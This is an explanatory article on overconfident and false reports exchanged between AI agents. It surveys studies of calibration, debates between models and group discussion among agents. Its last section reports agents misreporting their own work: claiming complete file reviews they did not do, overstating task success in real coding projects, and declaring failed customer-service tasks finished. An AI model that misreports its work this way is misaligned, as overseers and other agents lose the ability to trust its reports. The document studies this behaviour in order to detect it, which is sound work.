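# Overconfident reports and false agreement between AI agents

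## What does an agent claim when it says it is confident or that it agrees?

Overconfidence and false agreement are faults in the messages that AI agents send one another. Developers increasingly build software in which several agents share a job. One assigns a task, and another does it and sends back a short report, often saying how sure it is or confirming that both have the same goal. The receiving agent has to act on this report, usually without seeing the work behind it. The report can be wrong about the facts, about what the sender did, or about whether the two agents understood the same thing.

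### Agents, orchestrators and a handoff

A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. On its own, the model only produces text. An agent combines a model with software that turns some of the model's output into actions, such as opening a file, running a command or searching the web, and feeds back the results so the model can pursue a task over many steps. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents more briefly as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

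Agents can also give work to other agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common layout in which a central agent, the orchestrator, breaks a job into parts, assigns them to specialised delegates and combines the results. The delegates, which Anthropic calls subagents, generally cannot see the whole task.

Suppose an online shop's order program crashes when an order has no delivery date. A user and an orchestrator decide that the parser, which turns raw order text into usable data, should pass on a blank when the date is missing, because the invoicing code expects a blank. The orchestrator then sends a subagent this prompt: "Fix the crash on orders without a delivery date, keep the interface we settled on, and run the tests." The subagent reads some files, changes the parser so that a missing date produces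 an error message, runs a test command and reports: "The bug is in the parser. I ran all the tests. We agree on the interface, 90% sure."

The subagent never saw the conversation about the blank. It took "interface" to mean the name of the parser's main function and the inputs it accepts, and it changed neither.

This setup is ordinary. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation of its toolkit for building agents, explains that a subagent normally starts with a fresh conversation. The subagent has its own standing instructions and often a file of project notes, but the orchestrator sends it only a text prompt and receives only its final message. The exception is a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the conversation so far. In the personal assistant described in *SemaClaw* (2026), the orchestrator also receives the result without the reasoning that led to it. *Multi-agent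 Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system for writing machine-checkable proofs in which the orchestrator can attach background notes, such as a list of statements already known to be false, but the subagent can't see the orchestrator's conversation. This separation is useful because a subagent can read dozens of files without filling up the orchestrator's limited working memory.

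Words like "sure" and "agree" need some caution when a program uses them. Reid and colleagues say an agent "plans" when it produces outputs that people would associate with planning if a person had produced them, without claiming that it has a humanlike mind. "I am confident" and "we agree" can be read the same way, as outputs, and one can ask how often they are true.

### Facts, work and shared understanding

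The subagent's report makes three claims, and a single "90% sure" could attach to any of them.

| Claim | What would make it true | Evidence that could check it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| "The bug is in the parser" | The parser's code causes the crash | Reproduce the crash, change only the parser, see whether the crash goes away |
| "I ran all the tests" | The subagent ran every test in the project, on the final version of the code | The log of commands and their output |
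| "We agree on the interface" | Orchestrator and subagent would make the same choice wherever the interface matters | Separate answers from both to the same question about the interface |

One of these claims can be true while another is false. The subagent may be right about the parser but have run only 12 of the project's 340 tests. Or it may have run all 340 and still have built the wrong thing, because the tests don't cover missing dates.

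Checking a claim about the world takes an experiment or a trustworthy reference, and the answer doesn't depend on who makes the claim. A claim about the agent's own work should be the easiest to check, because the software around the model can keep a complete record. Anthropic reports that it could not tell why its research agents were missing "obvious information" until it added full tracing, a running log of what the agents did. But the log goes to the developers, and by default the orchestrator receives only the agent's final message, which contains the claim but not the record needed to check it. Overclaiming means reporting something that the record contradicts.

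A claim to agree differs from a claim to be confident because it is about whether two readings of the same words match, and the subagent has access to only one of those readings.

### Calibration, with an example

Calibration is the match between how sure a speaker says it is and how often its claims turn out true. A perfectly calibrated agent is right in 70% of the cases where it states 70%, in 90% of the cases where it states 90%, and so on for every level. In symbols, for every stated confidence *p*:

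P(claim is true | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*

Overconfidence means that stated confidence is higher than the rate at which the claims turn out true.

Suppose the shop's subagent reports "90% sure we agree" at each of 20 handoffs. After each one, a developer separately asks the orchestrator and the subagent the same question about the plan. Their answers match in 14 of the 20 cases, or 70%, so the subagent was overconfident by 20 percentage points. If its 90% had been calibrated, the answers would have matched in 18 cases on average.

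Twenty is a small sample, but bad luck is a poor explanation for the shortfall. If the agent's 90% were accurate and the handoffs were independent, it would score 14 or fewer in about one of every ninety such sets of twenty. The size of the shortfall is much less certain, because a 95% interval for the underlying rate of agreement runs from about 48% to about 85%.

Gaps in real systems can be far wider than in this example. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%, a gap of 55 points. Someone can score success at a task by looking at the result, but claims of agreement need a different test, so the figure doesn't carry over to them.

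An overconfident score can still be useful if it is lower in the cases that go wrong. The agent in the example gives 90% every time, so the orchestrator can't tell from the scores which six handoffs went wrong. If the agent had instead given 95% in the 14 good cases and 80% in the 6 bad ones, its average would still be about 90% and it would still be badly overconfident, but the orchestrator would know which handoffs to recheck. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) takes roughly this position on agents' self-reported scores. It found that predicted confidence consistently exceeded observed success under all three methods it compared. It concludes that such scores can help to rank cases, but that they should not be read as probabilities until they have been corrected against observed results.

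*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates confidence that the current answer or step is correct from confidence that the whole run will succeed. The gap between the two grows quickly with the number of steps. If an agent is right 95% of the time at each of ten steps, mistakes are independent, and any single mistake spoils the outcome, the agent finishes correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) lists these compounding errors and uncertainty from external tools among the reasons why methods for calibrating single answers do not carry over to agents. If a subagent reports that it is "95% sure" about its last edit and the orchestrator reads this as a forecast for the whole job, the orchestrator will be far too optimistic, even if the figure was accurate for the edit.

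All of this concerns stated confidence, the number or phrase in the message. Language models also compute a probability for every piece of text they produce, and researchers can calculate a confidence score from these probabilities. That score may not match the stated confidence, and the receiving agent normally sees only the message.

### Why the test needs both parties

The subagent could try to check whether it agrees with the orchestrator by rereading the prompt. If it found nothing odd, it might raise its confidence to 95%, but it would have learned only that its own reading is consistent. The orchestrator could check its own reading the same way and become just as confident, even if the two readings differed.

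*Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a paradox in asking the participants in a conversation whether they agree. They would already have voiced any disagreement they were aware of, and they cannot describe one they have not noticed. "Are you sure we agree?" is therefore a weak test for disagreement.

They avoid this problem by asking participants about the plan rather than whether they agree. Each participant answers the same multiple-choice questions alone, because a subagent that sees the orchestrator's choice first can copy it. For the shop, one question could be what the parser passes to the invoicing code when an order arrives with no delivery date. The options might be a blank, an error message, or today's date. If the orchestrator picks the blank and the subagent picks the error message, their answers show a disagreement that neither of them suspected. Because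 the options are fixed in advance, nobody has to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

Liu and colleagues tried this on 18 real working meetings with 43 human participants. A model they had trained to write such questions found an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed they had not voiced. The study tested people rather than agents, but the test has limits for both. The participants rejected about one in twenty of the questions on which their answers had differed, for example because they had already discussed the point or because the options did not differ in any way that mattered. Matching answers are also weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. The model's questions caught only 52.9% of the distinct disagreements that it and two other models found in total, so a pair can agree on every question asked and still differ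 elsewhere. The 14 out of 20 in the example therefore depends on the questions, and easier ones would have made the agent look better.

Psychologists of language have studied the human version of this problem. People in a conversation rely on common ground, which is what they take to be shared between them. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe it as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions. Each speaker has to estimate what it includes. Clark and Schaefer, in *Contributing to Discourse*, drew on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker to argue that each participant makes his or her own presuppositions about what is common, and they added that these vary from person to person, usually not too drastically. That is probably fair for two people in the same office, but a subagent with only a three-clause prompt has much less to base its estimate on.

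Grounding is the work of getting something into the common ground by checking understanding and repairing what went wrong. Clark and Brennan describe two phases, in which one party presents an utterance and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. The speaker cannot know whether he succeeded until that evidence arrives, and both must believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. An "uh huh" signals only that the listener *thinks* she has understood, while a reply that builds on what came before gives stronger evidence. Clark and Brennan quote Groucho Marx telling Chico, "I want you to meet Mr. Jones", to which Chico answers, "Awright, where should I meet him?" Had Chico stopped at "Awright", Groucho would have had no reason to suspect a misunderstanding. An agent that says "We agree on the interface" gives the same weak evidence as "Awright"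 alone. Adding more confirmations leads to the harder problem of common knowledge, where each side knows, knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

Private context, meaning whatever one party knows, assumes or intends but has not said in the conversation, hides the misunderstanding. Liu and colleagues include both goals that people pursue without announcing them and premises that they consider too settled to state. People hold this context in their heads, but between an orchestrator and a subagent, much of it is in a text file that the developer chose not to pass on. This makes the problem worse, since only one agent has almost everything the user said. It also makes the problem easier to fix, because a developer can copy a conversation into a fork, which is impossible with a colleague's memory.

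### Vague words, honest errors and lies

Ordinary language is poorly suited to stating uncertainty. "Fairly confident", "should work now" and "done" have no fixed probability, and two agents may read them differently. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) lists unstated thresholds in words like "soon" and jargon with no shared definition among the sources of ambiguity. Adding a number solves only part of the problem. "90% sure we agree on the interface" gives a probability but doesn't specify which choices about the interface it covers. Someone has to specify those choices before anyone can score the claim, and the question put to both parties does this.

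Abbaschian also distinguishes a misunderstanding, in which the listener reconstructs a meaning different from the one the speaker intended, from a disagreement, in which the listener understands the message correctly and rejects it. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), which deals with negotiating agents, makes a similar distinction in its labelling rules. Two agents that want the same scarce resource have a conflict of preferences, while two agents that hold incompatible beliefs about the rules or about what is feasible are working from different models of the situation. False agreement is a failure of understanding in which a conversation ends in apparent agreement although the parties would act on different readings. The shop's orchestrator and subagent never discussed what the invoicing code should get, so they have not disagreed about it.

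In Abbaschian's table, a speaker deceives only if it deliberately tries to create a false belief. An agent can be wrong or overconfident without intending to mislead anyone. Overconfidence shows up only over many claims. One false claim made with 90% confidence doesn't show it, because a calibrated agent gets one in ten of those claims wrong. Reid and colleagues emphasise unreliability because, in July 2025, they judged that most risks to organisations came from agents that were not capable enough rather than from strategic deception. They also told readers to keep watching the evidence of scheming as models improve.

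It can be impossible to tell from a single message why an agent overclaimed. In the shop example, a log would show that 12 tests ran and that the subagent reported running the full set. That is enough to call the report overclaiming, but not to tell whether the subagent mistook the parser's 12 tests for the full set, lost track of what it had run, or wrote the sentence because reports of finished work usually contain one like it.

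## How accurate is the confidence that models state when they talk to each other?

Stated confidence is usually too high, especially on hard questions. In two large experiments on conversations between models, it also rose as the models talked, even when they were wrong. Most of the evidence comes from models answering questions alone.

### One model answering alone

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, summarise three early results. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that when a model had only been trained to predict text, its internal probabilities matched its accuracy fairly well. Developers usually then train the model on human ratings of its answers, which makes it a better assistant but tends to make those probabilities less reliable. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that when models with this extra training were asked to state their confidence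 as a number, it was a better guide to their accuracy on factual questions than their internal probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared ways of asking for confidence and found that better prompts helped modestly, but the models stayed overconfident.

Models are still overconfident on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, using an analysis registered in advance. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

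The gap between stated confidence and accuracy depended heavily on difficulty. On science trivia and school reading questions, every model but the smallest was underconfident. To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given only the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models then stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which was compared with the real chance from American life tables. For guesses within one year, the models stated a 34.2% chance on average, but the real chance was 9.6%. Across the whole test, the five models that work through a problem at length before answering stated an average of 53.5%, close to the real 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models were overconfident, stating an average of 66.5% when the real figure was 52.8%.

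An agent's job is often closer to the hard end, which fits the wide gap that Kaddour and colleagues found.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They marked each answer with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome:

(*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the stated confidence as a fraction, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better: at 90% confidence, a wrong answer scores 0.81 and a right one scores 0.01. On average, a model scores best by stating its true chance of being right.

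Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105). Claude tended to be underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, scored 0.367. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a score above that baseline as a sign of poor calibration, but the Brier score also depends on how often a model is right. A model that was right half the time and always stated 50% would be perfectly calibrated and would still score 0.25. No perfectly calibrated model can expect a worse score than that. Flash-Lite's result therefore does show serious miscalibration, while some of the other four may simply have found the questions hard.

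Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models. On a quiz about reading charts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and got 97.1% of the answers right. Anthropic's Fable 5 also got 97.1% right but stated an average confidence of only 89.3%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% and got 84.3% right. Because GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini stated almost the same confidence, an agent receiving their answers could not have told from those figures that Gemini was wrong more than five times as often.

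Sánchez also gave six models the harder task of finding facts in a folder padded with irrelevant documents. Accuracy fell to between 67.5% and 80.5%, and he reports that stated confidence was the same for right and wrong answers. The task had only 41 questions, and when he audited the automatic grader, he found that several conclusions depended on how it marked answers.

The confidence a model states in a single reply also doesn't show how it will respond to disagreement. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to state more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but it was extremely susceptible to simply being told it was wrong.

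### Two debaters who both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen tested whether models lower their confidence when they meet opposition. They ran their experiment between February and May 2025. The ten models, all old by now, came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Qwen, and included o3-mini, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Pairs of different models held 60 debates on six motions, such as whether governments should regulate space activities instead of running them. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing round. In each round, a model could read all the speeches from earlier rounds, but not its opponent's speech from the current one. After every speech, each model placed a bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory and wrote down its reasons, neither of which its opponent could see. To encourage care, the prompt included an instruction to think of the bets as dollar amounts.

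The models' opening bets averaged 72.9%, and the average rose to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both models' closing bets were above 75%. The paper's breakdown of these bets shows that both were above 50% in all 60 debates.

Nobody needs to decide who won to see that these bets were too high. One side wins each debate, so for debaters A and B:

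P(A wins) + P(B wins) = 100%

Each debate has one winner and one loser, so the debaters' overall win rate is exactly 50%, and their average closing bet of 83.3% on their own victory is 33 points too high. This holds whichever side the judges pick, which is useful because Prasad and Nguyen had no trustworthy judge. Their panel of six AI judges was unanimous in only 38.3% of debates and awarded 71.7% of all debates to the side opposing the motion.

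Both sides of a single debate can reasonably be this confident, although the paper calls it a logical impossibility. Two card players with good hands can each expect to win because neither sees the other's cards, and each debater placed its closing bet before seeing the other side's closing speech. Over many debates, however, debaters who give themselves a chance above 75% should win more than 75% of the time, and these models did not. Both sides made closing bets above 75% in 37 debates, and only one side did in another 19, for a total of 93 such bets. At most one side can win each debate, so at most 56 of the 93 bets, or about 60%, can have been on the winner.

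One side might still have been stronger in some of these pairings, so Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself, in three versions of 60 debates each.

| Debate | Opening bet | Rebuttal bet | Closing bet | Both above 75% at the end |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of the same model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
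| Copies, with bets visible to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Even models that knew they were facing an identical opponent finished with an average stated confidence of 75.2% that they would win. Telling them that their chance of winning was 50% brought the opening average down to exactly 50%, but it gradually rose again. About half of that rise came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max, which had started below 50%, so part of the rise was a correction. o3-mini and QwQ-32B correctly finished at 50%.

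Making the bets visible seems to have changed little, though it is unclear whether those models were given the 50% figure. According to the main text, this version leaves the figure out, but the prompt in the appendix includes it.

The paper also understates how often both sides finished above 50%. It puts the share at 61.7% of all 240 debates, but that figure leaves out debates in which one side was between 51% and 75% and the other was above 75%. Including them raises the share to 87.5%.

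People also overestimate their chances of winning debates. In a study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, American college debaters put their chance of winning at about 65% on average. Their estimates varied far more than the models' did, which suggests that they were responding more to their own situation.

### Groups that become surer of a wrong answer

Agents' confidence rises when they look for an answer together, as it does when they debate, even though they have less reason than debaters to sound sure.

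*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied groups that usually had three, five or seven agents. In the standard setup, each agent first answered alone and gave a confidence score. In later rounds, the agents saw one another's answers, scores and explanations, and could revise their own. The discussion ended when they agreed. If they still disagreed after five rounds, a moderator chose an answer.

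The groups attempted 7,300 tasks in subjects such as finance, medicine, ethics and coding. They got 3,543 wrong, 3,211 of them after more than one round of discussion. Pitre and colleagues sorted these 3,211 discussions by what had gone wrong. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarized each discussion with supporting evidence and proposed short descriptions of the errors. The researchers set six broad categories in advance and built narrower labels from the descriptions, partly by using software to group similar ones. A discussion could receive several labels. To check the automatic labels, three people annotated each of 200 failed discussions. The automatic labels' agreement with the agreed human labels was 0.91 for the broad categories and 0.84 for the narrow labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

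Agents failed to correct an error in 94.9% of the failed discussions, and the group reached or chose its answer in a flawed way in 83.4%. In 59.6%, agents converged too early or followed the majority without checking the answer independently, which Pitre and colleagues call premature consensus.

On the six datasets that did not involve coding, premature consensus appeared in 71% of the failed discussions and 20% of the 500 successful ones.

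Much of the gap between 71% and 20% probably comes from how the discussions were labelled and how hard the questions were, so it is not strong evidence that hasty agreement leads to wrong answers. The labelling prompt for failed discussions was worded as if something had gone wrong, while the prompt for successful ones did not reveal the outcome. In the same study, Pitre and colleagues made a fairer comparison while building an early-warning monitor. They paired 304 discussions so that each pair had one right and one wrong answer to the same question, and had a model label them without being told which were right. It found premature consensus in 134 of them, so hasty agreement is evidently common, but those 134 were split almost evenly between right and wrong answers.

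The confidence scores don't depend on these labels. From the first round to the last, stated confidence rose by an average of 5.54 points in discussions that ended with the right answer and by 10.49 points in those that ended with a wrong one. Final confidence was 93.1% in the first group and 89.3% in the second.

Subtracting the rises from the final figures puts the agents' initial confidence at roughly 88% in the discussions that ended right and 79% in those that ended wrong. That gap of almost 9 points shrank to less than 4 by the end. The first-round scores alone would have given an orchestrator some warning of which answers to recheck, but the final scores had lost most of it. Wrong discussions had more room to rise because they started lower, so their larger increase doesn't mean that being wrong makes agents more confident.

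The agents were all open-weight models, which developers release for others to run, and many were small. The usual group had three models, with 3 billion, 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time under simple prompts, whether they are right or wrong. That may help explain why confidence was so high even at the end of discussions that reached a wrong answer. It doesn't explain why confidence rose, since a score already at the top of the scale can't go up. The figures may be quite different for the larger models that companies now use as agents.

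### Are the numbers an artefact of the prompt?

A sceptic could argue that a model's "83%" is not a real estimate of its chance of winning, because the models in Prasad and Nguyen's debates were playing advocates. The template for the rebuttal speech included the headings "Why We Prevail" and "Why We Win", so each model had just written a case for its own victory when it stated its confidence. When a different prompt asked the models to consider why their opponent might win, confidence in debates between copies of the same model rose by 3.1 points instead of 11.1.

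The betting rules may also have distorted the numbers. According to the paper, the winner receives both bets and the loser loses its own. This could mean that the winner gains an amount equal to both bets. If a debater has a chance *p* of winning and bets *b*, its bet then adds (2*p* − 1) × *b* to its expected gain. That is positive for any chance above 50%, so a debater with a 60% chance should bet the full 100. The rule could also mean that the winner gets its own stake back along with the opponent's. A higher bet then only adds to the possible loss, so the debater should bet nothing. Under either reading, a debater with a 60% chance has a reason to bet something other than 60, whereas it would get its best expected Brier score by stating 60.

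One debater followed this logic. It assumed that its copy would also bet high, and concluded that it should "bet the maximum amount to get the max dividend". Such tactics seem to have been rare. Another model compared the bets with the private reasoning behind them, and judged that only 3.1% of bets in debates between different models were higher than the reasoning supported. This is a rough check, because about 60% of that reasoning contained no number. Still, a few strategic bets can't account for an average 33 points too high.

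A study of single models gives the sceptic better support. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models a question and a possible answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. When the models gave a percentage, it averaged 18 points higher for answers presented as their own. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 35 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3.

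If the same holds between agents, a subagent and an orchestrator could state quite different levels of confidence in the same answer just because one of them wrote it. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also warn that the percentages in their test may partly reflect how models follow instructions or respond to a prompt's framing.

The accuracy of a stated percentage matters to the agent that receives it, even though the percentage shouldn't be treated as a direct measurement of the model's internal state. The prompt can also affect the percentage, so a developer who measures and corrects an agent's overconfidence under one prompt can't assume that the correction will still work after rewriting the prompt.

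### Can discussion justify more confidence?

Confidence should rise when new evidence supports an answer. But new evidence can't justify a rise in debaters' average confidence, because anything that makes one side more likely to win makes the other less likely to. If one debater had good reason to go from 70% to 85%, its opponent's confidence should have fallen by 15 points. In a cooperative group, new evidence can justify higher confidence for every member.

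Pitre and colleagues' figures suggest that this often happened. The initial majority was right in about 39% of discussions, and the final answer was right in about 56%. Groups switched from a wrong majority answer to the right one in 20.7% of discussions, and from right to wrong in only 3.6%. Switches from wrong to right were more common on five of the six datasets. The exception was ethics, where groups switched from right to wrong in 12.3% of discussions and from wrong to right in 3.3%.

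After discussion, accuracy was therefore about 17 points higher, while stated confidence was 5 to 10 points higher. The comparison is rough because accuracy was measured for the group and confidence for its individual members. Still, the figures suggest that discussion improved calibration on average by narrowing the gap between confidence and accuracy. Agents remained overconfident, however, and were about 90% sure of answers that were right 56% of the time. The confidence scores also became less useful for identifying wrong answers, because confidence rose most in discussions that ended with one.

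Agents that changed their answers did better in that their confidence rose more when the group ended up right (10.6 points) than when it ended up wrong (7.4 points). The added confidence therefore partly reflected the evidence, but agents became more confident after a change even in groups that ended up wrong.

The speed of agreement was a better guide to accuracy than the agents' stated confidence. Groups that reached consensus in the first round, before members had seen one another's answers, were right 82.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% when the discussion went on longer. Easy questions probably explain much of the difference, since agents are more likely to agree on them immediately. An orchestrator could still treat a lack of first-round agreement as a warning, provided the system records each agent's answer before the discussion.

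## Can an agent rely on another agent's report of its own work?

An agent can't rely on another agent's report of its own work without some way to check it. In 2026, several research groups compared agents' reports with logs of their actions, or with the state they left a database in. Agents often claimed to have finished work they hadn't, although the rates varied widely between models and tasks.

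### Checking a report against the record

In the shop example, the log was enough to show that the subagent had overclaimed about its tests. The same comparison between report and log works for any tool call, such as a request to open a file or run a command.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on this kind of comparison in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They count a final response as overclaiming only if the agent's own context contains the evidence against it. The context is the text a model can use when it writes, including the results of its tool calls.

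The test compares an agent's report with the log of what it did, so the result doesn't depend on why the agent misreported something. The test also doesn't measure the quality of the work, so an agent that fails at its task can still pass by reporting the failure accurately.

A log of actions isn't enough to verify every claim. "The customer's refund has gone through" is true only if the payment system contains the refund, so a checker has to look there.

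### Reviews that agents could have finished

Smyth and colleagues' benchmark, OverclaimBench, consists of five review jobs: a security audit, a check of cloud infrastructure, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a review of mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next stretch of work. Each job has between 100 and 519 files to review, and the prompt asks the agent for a one-page brief and an account of how it scoped its review.

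The jobs were long but feasible. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and the largest job took up only 76% of the smallest one among the proprietary models. Smyth and colleagues did not break any tools or withhold any files. They contrast this with work by Guo and colleagues (2026), who did both and found that agents hid the obstacle and reported success.

The test covered twelve models. Eight were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, each run in its maker's own coding tool. The other four were open-weight models, all run in Anthropic's Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, but every other pairing of model and job was run 20 times, for a total of 1,140 runs.

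The rule for counting a file as touched was lenient. A file counted if the agent or one of its subagents received at least one line that appears in no other file. A search that returned such a line was enough, but a list of file names was not. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half the lines.

Smyth and colleagues also planted one to four defects in each job, such as full payment-card numbers in a billing service's records or a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Before the runs, they listed every line an agent would need to see to identify each defect. They confirmed that a model reported the defect when it saw only the relevant files, and stopped reporting it once they removed the defect.

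Software determined which files each agent had touched. When a review was incomplete, a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, used the agent's written report and the list of touched and untouched files to classify the report as admitting the gap, omitting it, or falsely claiming a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call reports in the last two categories misleading. Skimmed files counted as touched, so an agent could not be marked down for claiming to have read a file it had only skimmed.

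Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). They gave misleading reports in 622 of those (80.4%). That share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

| Review and report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and admitted the gap | 152 | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, and left the gap out | 213 | 42.0% |
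| Incomplete, but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", after accessing 175 of them. The one defect it missed was in a file it had never opened.

Omissions could be subtler. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them. Models could also be open about what they had not read. In another run, Opus 5 read 74 proofs line by line and described a group it had not read as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

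An orchestrator that accepted every claim of a complete review in this test would have been wrong at least 53% of the time. Of those claims, 409 were false and at most 366 could have been true, because only 366 runs touched every file.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. They probably missed more because they hadn't read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read, and almost none of the others. Agents that admitted a gap warned their readers that the review was incomplete, but they missed even more defects, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot.

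A model can read a file and still report on it inaccurately. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model one defective proof by itself, it sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct form and approved the proof. It also claimed to have checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given. A log of what the model read can't reveal this kind of error, because it would show only that the model received the faulty line.

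The percentages probably overstate how often agents mislead in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues used only five jobs, and made them demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They designed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

The labels also depend on a model judge, which gave the same label all eight times in 91.1% of the incomplete runs. When its labels varied, the difference was usually over whether a report had claimed a complete review or only failed to mention the gap. The judge was consistent, but this doesn't show that people would have agreed with it. Newer models may also do better. Anthropic reports, based on its own audit, that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have completed tasks.

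### Reports from real software projects

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects. They compared a random sample of 435 work reports with the conversation and tool records that preceded each one. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those.

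Smyth and colleagues define "unfaithful" more broadly than overclaiming. Their definition includes claims that go further than the records support, even if they might be true, and wrong explanations of technical behaviour. The 37% is also a share of all reports, while the 80% in OverclaimBench is a share of incomplete reviews.

To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues separately collected cases in which an agent admitted a problem after a user challenged its claim. They could classify 339 claims, some in more than one category, so the counts add up to more than 339.

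| Category | Claims | Example |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | Declaring a form finished when some of its controls were unchanged |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Reporting 14 pending tasks when the folder listed 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Presenting a guess about silent audio as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Calling a new release healthy because of a check on the old one |

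These cases leave out errors that no user noticed or that the agent never admitted, so the proportions may differ for misreporting as a whole.

In one case, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can review before accepting. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but the developer saw that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent had uploaded its work to the main repository, while the pull request was tracking the contributor's copy. The agent eventually sent the changes to that copy and confirmed that the pull request had received them.

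The merge, the tests and the upload were all real. A receiver who asked only whether the tests had passed would have got an accurate answer but still wrongly believed that the job was finished. Correcting a false claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user, with a median of three.

### Claims that a task succeeded

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' closing messages with the final state of a database. It defines false success as an agent claiming to have completed a task when the database shows otherwise.

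Most of Advani's data came from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Agents from eight model families failed 1,730 of 9,876 tasks. Advani sorted the closing messages of the failed runs by wording: 616 claimed success (false successes), 753 admitted failure and 361 were unclear. When people checked 200 of the labels, they agreed with 91.5%. False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which tended to argue in its written reasoning that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

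False success made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and shop tasks but only 3% in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could also check and change the system's state. That fits the idea that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check the result. But it rests on 15 false successes in a single setting, and Advani does not treat it as proof.

The rate was higher on a second set of tasks, AppWorld, where agents recorded either "success" or "fail" in a database. They recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that Advani analysed. Those runs used much older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

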